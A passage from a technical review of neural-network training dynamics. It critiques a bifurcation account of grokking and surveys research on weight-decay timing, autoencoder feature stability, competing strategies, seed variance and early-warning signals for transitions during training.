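Berglund and Gentz (2000), in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, proved bounds on how long such a lag lasts when a parameter drifts slowly through a pitchfork bifurcation, at speed r and with noise of intensity σ. The system stays near the old solution until the parameter is about √r past the threshold. With high probability, it leaves before the parameter is c√(r|log σ|) past the threshold, for some constant c. Reducing σ from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises this upper bound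 by only about 40 per cent.

In Yang's artificial data this lag was short, and the centres had visibly separated by the time the ratio reached about 1.3. In the grokking run whose values are listed, the ratio was about 9 at step 100. At that ratio, each iteration of the annealing algorithm would multiply a small separation by 9, so a separation of one millionth of the data's spread would become large within seven iterations. Yang's probe moves in smaller gradient steps, but slow growth near the threshold is still unlikely to explain a delay of 8,900 steps.

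A more basic difficulty is that the equation describes the probe's centres, but the late change happens in the encoder, which receives no gradient from the probe. The network also generalised at step 8,500 for every number of centres Yang tried. The probe's instability therefore cannot be what moves the network out of memorising. For Yang's account to hold, the network's own loss must have a matching unstable direction, but Yang analyses the probe's Hessian. Computing Hessian-vector products on saved checkpoints could help find that direction.

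### Weight decay and the length of the plateau

Yang then varied the weight decay in the standard setting, running three seeds at each level for up to 200,000 steps. A power law fitted to the results gives a delay of about 9,050 × (weight decay)^−1.23.

| Weight decay | Observed step of generalisation | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 | 151,987 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 | 65,006 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 | 39,554 |
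| 0.5 | 22,433 | 21,152 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 | 14,006 |
| 1.0 | 8,900 | 9,047 |

Yang says the fit is within about 10 per cent at every level, but it is 26 per cent too low at 0.2 and 16 per cent too low at 0.7. Results varied between seeds by about 30 per cent at both levels. On the paper's demonstration page, Yang calls the exponent an empirical fit that does not follow from the theory. Yang fitted it to all six levels, leaving none to test it on. The law also describes only one training set. When the training set held half of all sums, generalisation came at step 1,250 instead of 8,900.

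Yang claims that the ratio and the weight decay, both known at step 100, predict roughly when the network will generalise. But the ratio crosses 1 at almost the same step for every weight decay, so the forecast of the delay comes from the weight decay, which the experimenter chose before training.

Yang also fitted a formula for noise-activated escape, in which the logarithm of the delay falls linearly with weight decay. At a weight decay of 0.1, the formula gave about 88,000 steps, far below the observed 147,000. Yang concludes that the network drifts steadily off the plateau instead of escaping through a random push. This is plausible, since training on the full dataset produces no batch noise. But the experiment varied only the weight decay, so it doesn't test how the delay responds to noise.

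The runs without weight decay are weaker evidence than they seem. Yang stopped them at 50,000 steps, when the average runs with weight decay of 0.1 and 0.2 would not have generalised either. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found another reason such runs fail. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its output scores without changing its answers. *Softmax*, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, adds up their exponentials. When the correct answer's score is far enough ahead, rounding removes the other terms from the sum, and the gradient for that answer becomes exactly zero.

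Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. Their networks then generalised on modular addition without weight decay, while the weights grew. Yang's networks may have stopped learning because of rounding errors rather than a saddle.

Other theories explain the delay by the shrinking of the weights, without splitting prototypes. In Boursier and colleagues' theory, the slow drift begins after a time inversely proportional to the weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports the same relationship at intermediate weight decay. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, also predicted inverse proportionality, which is an exponent of −1, and measured an exponent of −0.95 in two-layer transformers, with 12 seeds per setting.

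Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, measured −1.26 ± 0.21 in one-layer transformers, close to Yang's exponent. In their account, the sum of squared weights V shrinks exponentially after memorisation, and the network cannot generalise until V reaches a threshold V*. The delay is then about

log(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ),

where V_mem is the value of V at memorisation, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and κ ≈ 0.24 is a measured correction for AdamW. At Yang's learning rate of 0.001, V would halve about every 1,400 steps with a weight decay of 1.0, and every 14,000 steps with 0.1.

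Truong and colleagues calibrated the constants on one setting and predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7 per cent, although the delays spanned a 41-fold range. This is a stricter test than Yang's fit. When they froze V or removed the weight decay at memorisation, none of six networks generalised, while all three controls did. Such failures may only be delays. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that holding the weights large delays generalisation, and only appears to prevent it when training stops too soon. Prieto and colleagues showed that generalisation does not always require smaller weights, but in ordinary AdamW training smaller weights explain the timing better than the probe does.

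### Networks that start above the threshold

Many networks have no crossing to observe. When Yang attached the probe to a CIFAR-10 image network, the ratio was already about 50 with random weights. Yang also trained a network on CIFAR-100 with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. Its ratio peaked at about 1,200 around epoch 35 and fell to about 40 by epoch 300, yet NC1 kept falling, which indicates that the classes were still getting tighter. A higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned more structure.

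Yang also tested the ratio as a warning sign of faulty training by changing DINO's settings on CIFAR-10. When a step called sharpening was removed, the ratio diverged from the normal run at epoch 2, and clustering accuracy diverged at epoch 10. Accuracy ended at about 25 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in the normal run. With small batches, the ratio also diverged at epoch 2, but accuracy ended higher than normal, at 70 per cent. An early divergence could therefore come before either a better or a worse result. Yang ran each condition only once and set the thresholds for what counted as a divergence after seeing the results.

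Language models start above the threshold because their representations vary much more in some directions than in others. In layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160M, the largest variance is about 380 times the average. The ratio was about 13 before the probe had learned anything. In a small language model trained from scratch, the ratio was between 7 and 20 at initialisation, even when the probe had only one centre and so could not split. A lower starting β could produce a crossing, but when it happened would depend on the β chosen.

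*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) dates the onset by tracking features across saved snapshots of a language model. It finds that most features begin to form around one point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. This method does not depend on the starting value of β, but it needs the snapshots, so it describes the onset only after it has happened.

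### Early ranking of autoencoder features

Yang trained a *sparse autoencoder* on a language model's activations to obtain a visible crossing in that model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few *features* in a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of input. Yang's main autoencoder had 2,048 features, with 64 active for each token, and was trained for 20,000 steps on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The language model's weights stayed fixed during this training, so β_c also stayed fixed.

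In the bifurcation theory, when a mixture with K centres first splits, K − 1 independent ways of separating the centres become unstable together. Small early differences then decide which centre goes where. Yang applies this picture to the autoencoder and calls it a *feature lottery*. It suggests that individual features should acquire their identities soon after the onset and partly keep them.

Yang measured a feature's identity by its *purity*, the share of its 100 most strongly activating tokens that belong to the most common part of speech among them. Yang dated the onset to step 261 using the peak of NC1, a measure that uses class labels, rather than the ratio. The rank correlation between features' purity at a given step and their final purity was 0.03 at step 46, 0.16 at the onset and 0.41 at step 1,000.

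Features in the top tenth at step 1,000 had a mean final purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth. The mean for all active features was about 0.58 in the one seed for which Yang reports it, so the top tenth were about 1.4 times as pure as the average active feature. Yang's abstract reports a 12-fold advantage for the top tenth over a baseline of 1/15, which is one over the number of parts of speech. But nouns alone make up 21 per cent of the tokens, and Yang calculates in the appendix that a feature with no preference would score 0.22. The top tenth's mean purity is a little under four times that score.

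The correlation stayed between 0.37 and 0.51 when Yang compared only features whose tokens were similarly common, and between 0.26 and 0.41 for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features. A second type of autoencoder gave a similar gap between the top and bottom tenths. The concentration of a feature's early activity did not usefully predict its final purity.

At step 1,000, though, much was still undecided. The correlation was 0.49 at step 2,154 and reached 0.88 only at step 10,000. Purity is also a coarse measure, since a feature for place names and a feature for all nouns can get the same score. A feature's score can stay high even if it switches from nouns to verbs, so a consistently high score doesn't prove that the feature still represents the same thing.

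The evidence linking the correlation to a bifurcation is weaker than the evidence for the correlation itself. Yang proves that directions partly persist in a simplified model with weak interactions, but the model predicts only that the correlation is positive, not that its value is 0.41. Gradual learning without a bifurcation could also produce a positive correlation. The proof requires the initial disturbance to exceed the noise scale by a factor of at least √((d − 1)/2), where d is the number of dimensions. Yang's simulation meets this condition with d = 10 and a factor of 5. Pythia's activations have 768 dimensions, so the factor would have to be at least about 20, and Yang did not measure it in Pythia.

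Independent work has also examined whether a feature from one autoencoder reappears in another trained from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 per cent of features were shared across seeds in a large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reports that in a small arithmetic transformer the reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, while agreement between seeds kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs. A feature that wins early in one run can therefore have no counterpart in another.

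*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Kurochkin, 2026) compared separate autoencoders and found that features which do not reappear individually still tend to lie in subspaces that do. This resembles Yang's picture, in which the data determine a shared set of directions and chance determines how features divide it. But the comparison does not test whether a bifurcation produced that division.

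Some of this instability can be predicted from a single run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six simple statistics, such as how close a feature lies to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. On Pythia-70M, it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency alone. When they fitted the classifier after 5 per cent of training and applied it to the statistics at the end, the figure fell to 70 per cent. Between those two points, the share of stable features among those they could label rose from 15 to 76 per cent.

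## How early in a run is the winner settled?

A strategy that leads early in training may later lose its lead. In Yang's autoencoders, for example, the features only partly kept their early ranking. Whether a strategy stays ahead depends on how fast each strategy grows and how strongly the leading one suppresses the others.

### Growth from small weights

Training usually starts from small random weights, and at first each strategy grows in proportion to its own size. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated this growth for a linear network with one hidden layer. Such a network learns the correlations between inputs and outputs as separate *modes*, each with a strength s in the data. If u is the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far, then, in suitable units of time,

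du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s but hardly changes the loss. Then it rises steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at time log(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), where u₀ is its starting value. If two modes start at 0.0001, one of strength 1.0 reaches this halfway point in 4.6 units of time and one of strength 0.8 in 5.6. If the weaker mode starts at 0.01 instead, it takes 2.7 units and gets there first.

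The formula is exact only for special starting weights that keep the modes from interacting. It was still a good approximation for linear networks that started with small random weights, and for a nonlinear network trained on the same data. However, Saxe and colleagues expect the nonlinear result to depend on the problem.

With several modes, the loss falls in steps. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjecture that gradient descent from very small weights passes close to a series of saddles, and that at each successive saddle the network's output depends on more independent directions of the input. They proved the part about the path between the first two saddles. Very wide networks with larger starting weights don't learn this way, because they begin near a global minimum and far from any saddle.

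### Calculating the order and timing

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned this picture into an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. It treats hidden units with weights near zero as dormant and the rest as active, and repeats these steps:

1. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction that would reduce the remaining error most. Its *utility* measures how well its output matches that error.
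2. The algorithm adds up each dormant unit's utility over time, multiplied by κ, the number of small weights that multiply together in the unit's output. The unit whose total first reaches its threshold becomes active.
3. The active units reduce the loss together until it stops falling. This changes the remaining error, which gives the dormant units new utilities.

For a unit of starting size r, the threshold is −log r when κ = 2 and 1/r − 1 when κ = 3. Halving r from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the threshold from 4.6 to 5.3 when κ = 2, and from 99 to 199 when κ = 3. Chance differences in starting weights therefore matter far more when three weights have to grow together than when two do.

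Kunin and colleagues applied the method to modular addition, using an input code in which some circle frequencies were stronger than others. The theory predicts that the network learns the strongest frequency first, and that the minimum waiting time for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength. In a test with p = 20 and frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in that order, and the algorithm closely matched the timing. The usual code, which gives each number its own input, contains every frequency at equal strength, so the starting weights must determine which frequencies the network chooses.

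The method covers only networks with one hidden layer or one layer of attention. Kunin and colleagues proved that, for one simple kind of linear network, the method converges to gradient descent as the starting weights shrink to zero. They also note that many loss curves have no visible steps.

### Temporary dominance and lock-in

Saxe's equation can be extended to two strategies that hold each other back:

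daᵢ/dt = 2aᵢ(sᵢ − aᵢ − c·aⱼ).

Here aᵢ is the current size of one strategy, aⱼ is the size of its rival, and c sets how strongly they compete. When c = 0, the two strategies follow independent copies of the original equation. When c = 1, the equation describes two modes that must share a single hidden unit with equal incoming and outgoing weights. Values above 1 are a hypothetical case in which each strategy limits its rival's growth more than its own.

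Suppose the better strategy has s = 1.0 and starts at 0.0001, while the worse one has s = 0.8 and starts at 0.01. With c = 1, the difference between their exponential growth rates is always 2(1.0 − 0.8) = 0.4. The better strategy starts 100 times smaller, so it catches up after log(100)/0.4, or about 11.5 units of time. At t = 5, the worse strategy has size 0.74 and the better one 0.05. By t = 20, the worse strategy has shrunk to 0.03 and the better one has grown to 0.96.

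With c = 1.5, the better strategy stops growing when its rival passes 2/3. It peaks at about 0.012 and then shrinks towards zero, while the worse strategy settles at 0.8. The worse strategy is then locked in, because the better strategy's growth rate is 2(1.0 − 1.5 × 0.8) = −0.4. To reverse the outcome, a disturbance would have to raise the better strategy to about 0.25. The better strategy would have won if it had started above roughly 0.0011. Without noise, the starting sizes therefore decided the outcome at t = 0, before either strategy was visible.

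The boundary between the two cases is c = 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. Just below it, temporary dominance can last a long time. While its rival is at full size, the better strategy grows only a fifth as fast at c = 1.2 as at c = 1. A long, steady lead is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. Measuring whether the trailing strategy is growing or shrinking is more informative, even if that strategy has no visible effect on behaviour yet.

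In Saxe and colleagues' linear networks with one hidden layer, a weaker mode cannot permanently prevent the network from learning a stronger one. If there are too few hidden units to learn every mode, the only stable solution contains the strongest ones. A weaker mode could permanently block a stronger one only with something these networks lack, such as the barrier that weight decay creates around zero in deeper networks.

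### Strategies that share parts

Competing strategies can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with two attention layers to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained two labelled characters, followed by an unlabelled character from the same class as one of them. The network could use *in-context learning*, finding the matching example and copying its label. It could also use a remembered-label strategy, recalling the character's usual label and picking it from the two in the sequence.

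The researchers swapped the two labels in test sequences to see which strategy was dominant. A network using in-context learning gives the swapped label, while one using the remembered-label strategy gives the usual one. In-context learning dominated first, the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then the remembered-label strategy dominated. This resembles both the race with c = 1 and the temporary ridge regression that Carroll and colleagues observed.

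The competition equation leaves out how much the two strategies shared. Both used almost the same second layer, and the network switched strategies by changing its first layer. Removing one strategy can therefore delay the other. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unpredictable from one sequence to the next, only in-context learning could work, yet the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training.

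They also tested when in-context learning stops being possible. They trained a network on data that could be solved only with the remembered-label strategy, saving checkpoints along the way. They then froze the second layer from each checkpoint and trained a network around it on data that required in-context learning. The network learned this task only when the checkpoint came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. When they instead continued training the whole network on the original data, in-context learning appeared temporarily from early checkpoints and never from late ones.

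From their mathematical model of the race, the researchers expected in-context learning to persist if it were no worse than its rival in the long run. To test this, they made the matching example identical to the character the network had to label. In-context learning then stayed dominant, so its usual disappearance resulted from the data and not from training time alone.

### One bifurcation, two sub-tasks

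Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, studied how a single change can advance one skill and set back another in recurrent networks. These networks feed their internal state back into themselves at every time step, and their weights determine whether that state settles at a fixed point, follows a closed orbit or does something else. Training changes the weights, so this behaviour can change at a bifurcation. The control parameter here depends on the weights, so bifurcation theory applies even if the loss landscape stays the same.

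Near such a bifurcation, disturbances to the network's state fade quickly in most directions and slowly in one or two. *Centre-manifold reduction*, a standard method, describes the behaviour using only the slow directions, and Hazelden and Shea-Brown extend it to learning. Effects along the slow direction accumulate over many time steps, so a small change in the weights alters the state mainly along one pattern. Training signals from every sub-task then have to pass through that pattern.

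Let gₘ be the overlap between this pattern and the error gradient of sub-task m, and let g be the sum of these overlaps over all sub-tasks. The loss of each sub-task then changes at a rate of approximately

dLₘ/dt = −k gₘ g,

where k is a positive constant. If two sub-tasks have overlaps of 3 and −1, then g = 2. The loss of the first falls at a rate of 6k and that of the second rises at 2k. Gradient descent still takes this direction because the total loss falls.

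In the main experiment, a network had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and follow an orbit from others. Around step 8,800, the loss for the fixed points dropped abruptly while the loss for the orbit rose. The orbit loss stayed high for much longer, although the network could eventually do both. The formula usually gave the correct sign for these changes, but it made a few large errors. It works best near isolated bifurcations. It predicts the immediate effect on each sub-task, but not which one the network will end up learning.

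### Dating commitment with branching copies

Researchers can also estimate when a run commits to a solution without a theory of how the strategies compete, by using the forked runs described in the first section. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for k steps, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two networks, they counted the copies as the same solution.

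| Network | Images | Share of training after which the copies agreed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 0 per cent |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.5 per cent |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 per cent |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection | 16 per cent |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20 per cent |

Copies made later have less time to move apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training the copies for a full-length run after every split, and the results did not change. The point at which a network becomes stable depends on the measure. When they used training error instead of test error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any checkpoint they tried.

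In this design, noise disturbs the copies at every step after the split. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested a single disturbance instead. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with the same random alterations. The disturbance was either random or in the direction of one extra training step, and they set its size relative to the starting weights.

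For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach solutions with a barrier between them. The same disturbances had much less effect when made only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about 10 per cent of the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier. When a run appears to commit to a solution therefore depends heavily on the disturbance used to test it, as in the simple landscape of the first section.

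Two networks can have a barrier between them only because their hidden units are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units to match the copies as closely as possible, but the barriers remained. A better matching might still exist, but copies with higher barriers also had less similar internal representations, which suggests real differences between them. Neither the barriers nor the distance between the copies grew exponentially, so the divergence does not fit the simplest mathematical model of an unstable system.

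More training does not always make a network harder to divert. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT language models, training them further on five specific tasks. On two of the tasks, the models with the longest previous training had the highest barriers. Longer previous training also reduced stability in some tests with OLMo, a larger language model.

These experiments show when a run commits to a region of the loss landscape, which may not be the same as committing to a strategy. Barez and colleagues describe a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that links the two. It holds that two networks must use different mechanisms if a barrier remains between them however their units are reordered. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) offers a possible reason. Copies without a barrier between them share the directions in which their weight matrices act most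 strongly, so averaging their weights preserves those directions. Disturbing these directions early in training removed the agreement and created a barrier at the same time. Comparing the copies' answers on held-out examples would test more directly whether they memorise or compute.

### Predicting the winner from the starting weights

If the starting weights determine the outcome, we may be able to predict it from them. Ding, Guo and colleagues tried this with modular addition in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024). The network's representation of the numbers starts with every circle frequency at roughly similar strength, but only three to five frequencies remain by the end of training.

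Ding and colleagues took ten random starting representations and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other weights and the training data. The correlation between a frequency's starting strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they then made one frequency much stronger than the rest at the start, it almost always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. This is good evidence that starting strength has a causal effect on survival.

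Frequencies that shrank more slowly in the first four training steps also survived more often. A classifier that used starting strength and this early change was correct for 83.8 per cent of frequencies. But for p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, predicting that every frequency will disappear is correct 83 to 90 per cent of the time. The classifier's accuracy is informative only if its test set contained a more even mix of surviving and disappearing frequencies.

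When Ding and colleagues made two frequencies strong and all others almost zero, the strongest always survived, but one of the near-zero frequencies sometimes recovered. The finished network needed three circles to bring its loss close to zero, so a frequency's chances depend partly on which others survive.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how one frequency wins out within a single hidden unit. When the starting weights are small, units hardly affect each other, and the frequencies within each unit compete. The winner usually starts relatively large and has incoming and outgoing weights that are nearly in phase.

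All these frequencies are ways of computing the sum, so the results do not show that we can predict from the starting weights whether a network will memorise. Starting weights may also be less informative when training is noisy. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that the noise and finite step size of ordinary training can erase traces of the starting weights that smoother descent may preserve.

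### Different outcomes from the same settings

Repeating a run with many random seeds shows how much chance matters for coarser strategies. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and a rule based only on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a network that follows the structural rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0.

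Eighty networks were trained per setting. When 90 per cent of the other training sentences favoured the structural rule, most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0. The scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70 per cent, which suggests they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Increasing the share of sentences that favoured the structural rule made networks more likely to learn it, but some still followed word order even when all the sentences favoured the structural rule.

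Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset only its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some of the 80 networks learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. The networks also formed two clusters on a continuous measure based on the probability of the correct answer, so the scoring rule did not create the split. Their ordinary training losses formed only one cluster.

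If runs that differ only in their seed settle on different strategies, the data and architecture did not fully determine the outcome. This doesn't show when each run settled. A seed can affect both the starting weights and the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues cite Dodge and colleagues, who found that the two contributed equally to differences between language models after fine-tuning. In such cases, a forecast from starting weights alone would miss much of the variation.

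Differences between runs can also be temporary. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models at successive checkpoints. Models with different seeds first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, and later slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. A split halfway through training therefore does not prove that the runs have settled on different outcomes.

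*Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (2026) tested whether an early measurement can identify the seeds that will succeed, using recurrent networks that had to remember information over long sequences. In an initial set of 65 runs, a flatter decay curve early in training was associated with later success. When a successful run was compared with an unsuccessful one with the same settings, the successful run had the flatter curve 73.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

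The researchers then fixed their test in advance and trained 195 new networks. The figure fell to 61.3 per cent, which passed the planned test, but an analysis that allowed for seeds shared between settings could not rule out chance. The validation loss after 100 updates did no better than guessing in either set of runs.

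## Do commitments give warning, and how well have forecasts done?

In the tests on recurrent networks, researchers looked for any early measurement that correlated with later success. Ecologists and climate scientists have a theory of what to measure. They derive warning signs from how a system behaves as its present state loses stability, and they identify abrupt changes that should come without warning. Forecasts of training can draw on this theory, but they also have to avoid false alarms and come early enough to be useful.

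### Why a weakening state gives warning

Suppose random jolts of strength σ disturb a system at the bottom of a valley with curvature k. A small displacement x then follows

dx/dt = −kx + jolts.

After a single jolt, x shrinks as exp(−kt), so recovery takes about 1/k. The jolts add variance at a constant rate σ², and the slope removes it at a rate of 2k times the current variance. The two rates balance when the variance is σ²/(2k). The correlation between x now and x after time Δt, called the *autocorrelation*, is exp(−kΔt).

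| Curvature k | Recovery time | Variance, with σ = 1 | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), lists three warning signs, which are slower recovery from a disturbance, higher variance and higher autocorrelation. The first is the critical slowing down described in the clustering example. An observer can measure the other two from the system's ordinary fluctuations, without deliberately disturbing it. Researchers have confirmed the slowing in controlled experiments with lasers and neurons. In one analysis of past climates, autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt shifts examined.

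How the recovery rate k falls depends on the bifurcation. In the landscape x⁴/4 − rx²/2, k equals −r before the split, so a straight line through two measured values of k gives the threshold, as in the clustering example. In the tilted landscape, k is about 2.6√(0.385 − h) near the edge where the left valley disappears. A straight line through measured values of k would place that edge too late. Extrapolating k² works better because it falls linearly near the edge.

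A discontinuous transition, such as the one in the tilted landscape, can also give warning. This requires the control parameter to change slowly and the noise to be weak enough that the system stays in its valley until the valley disappears.

### Measuring the signs during training

In gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηk. If the gradient noise has variance σ², the displacement's variance is about ησ²/(2k). If η and k both halve, the variance stays the same, so it doesn't rise to give warning. The noise also shrinks as the network fits its training examples, which lowers the variance for a reason unrelated to stability. Scheffer and colleagues warn that such trends in the disturbances can distort or counteract the expected signals, or produce false ones.

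Slower recovery takes longer to measure. With η = 0.01 and k = 0.1, recovery takes about 1,000 steps, and a window of 20,000 steps estimates the variance with a standard error of about 32 per cent. If k halves, the variance doubles, but the error over the same window grows to about 45 per cent. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* also stresses that detection depends on the length of the record and the sampling frequency. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) adds that variance sometimes does not rise before a bifurcation.

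Training does slow near a threshold in a classifier simple enough to solve. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) trained it on two clouds of points, well separated along one axis and noisy along all the others. For large datasets, the classifier eventually generalises perfectly if the ratio of dimensions to training examples is below 1/2, and never if it is above. As the ratio rises towards 1/2, the delay before generalisation grows without limit, because the loss becomes almost flat in some directions.

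Because the ratio is fixed within each run, the slowing appears when runs are compared and does not build up during a single run. Runs with ratios just below and just above 1/2 can both stay near an overfitted solution for a very long time, so an observer can infer from slowness that a threshold is near, but not which side of it the run is on.

Near such a threshold, chance can decide whether a run generalises. The experiments in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) used networks with about 12,000 parameters. A comparison across matched seeds showed that changing the number of processor threads changed which runs grokked but not the overall rate. Before that comparison, the change had seemed to cut the share of runs that grokked from 95 to 55 per cent. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict the share of runs that will generalise near the threshold, but not whether a particular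 run will.

### Jumps that come without warning

Noise can move a system to another state while its current state is still stable. In the tilted landscape at h = 0, a ridge of height 0.25 separates two equally deep valleys, each with curvature 2. With noise of temperature 0.05, the standard escape formula gives an average wait of about 660 time units before the ball crosses. Throughout that wait, the ball recovers from a small disturbance in about half a time unit, and its variance and autocorrelation show no trend because the landscape isn't changing.

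Such a wait is also memoryless, so after 600 units without a jump, the expected remaining wait is still 660 units. Even a forecaster who knows the landscape and the noise exactly can only say that the jump has a 90 per cent chance of coming between about 34 and 2,000 units from now.

If Ersoy and Wiesner are right that grokking is an escape of this kind, the same limit applies to it. Learning rate and batch size, both known before training starts, would determine the average delay, but the timing in a single run would remain largely random. They also predict that a task with several learnable features can produce several jumps, up to one per feature.

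A parameter that changes too fast can have the same effect without any noise. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this *rate-dependent tipping*. If the valley moves sideways at speed r without changing shape, the system trails behind the valley floor by about r/k. When this lag exceeds the distance to the ridge, the system leaves the valley.

One of their examples is

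dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where λ increases at speed r. The valley's curvature stays at 2√μ and the ridge stays 2√μ away. For μ = 1, the simple rule would allow speeds of up to 4. The pull towards the valley floor weakens with distance, however, so the system actually escapes once r exceeds 1. In a simple climate model, Ashwin and colleagues moved the parameters smoothly from one safe setting to another. The simulated climate recovered when the speed was 0.18 per year and ran away when it was 0.19.

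Some of these cases may still be predictable. In the equation above, the system settles at a constant distance behind the valley floor and recovers towards that position at a rate of 2√(μ − r). If the speed rises gradually, an observer who measures recovery around that position will see it slow. Ashwin and colleagues, however, regard noise-driven jumps as intrinsically unpredictable.

The usual signals therefore require the parameter to change much more slowly than the system recovers. An abrupt change in training data or learning rate breaks this condition.

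### Scoring a forecast

Early-warning signals can also appear when nothing is about to change. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show these signals but never have a critical transition. A study of forecasts has to include such cases to measure how often alarms are wrong.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, describes a way to score forecasts made during training runs. The *event* is the first time the network's behaviour passes a fixed threshold. The forecaster sees only the measurements made so far and may raise one alarm per run. If the alarm comes before the event, the lead time is the number of steps between the two. An alarm after the event gets no credit, and an event with no alarm counts as a miss. Runs in which the event never happens are *negatives*, and the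 false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that set off an alarm.

Howe groups negative runs by why the event didn't happen. A run may have ended too soon, in which case an alarm could have been right. It may have learned the wrong structure. Or the experimenter may have made the event impossible, for instance by removing the data that the capability depends on. These blocked runs are the cleanest test of false alarms, because any alarm they trigger must be false.

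Earlier warnings usually come with more false alarms. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a loose alarm threshold gave up to 16 days' notice, but its false-positive rate was above 50 per cent. A stricter threshold had a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent and detected up to 65 per cent of collapses.

The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common the change it predicts is. Suppose a method raises an alarm in 65 per cent of runs that undergo the change and 10 per cent of runs that don't. Then 87 per cent of alarms are correct if half of all runs undergo the change, but only about 25 per cent are correct if one run in twenty does.

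The forecasts of grokking and induction heads below all predict a visible change in behaviour. A network may have committed to its new strategy well before that change, and finding out when it committed would require forked runs.

### Losses that fluctuate together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, look for warning signs in the losses on individual examples. They reason that a new capability affects many examples at once. When the network starts moving in a direction that affects all of these examples, their losses should begin to rise and fall together, possibly before the average loss improves.

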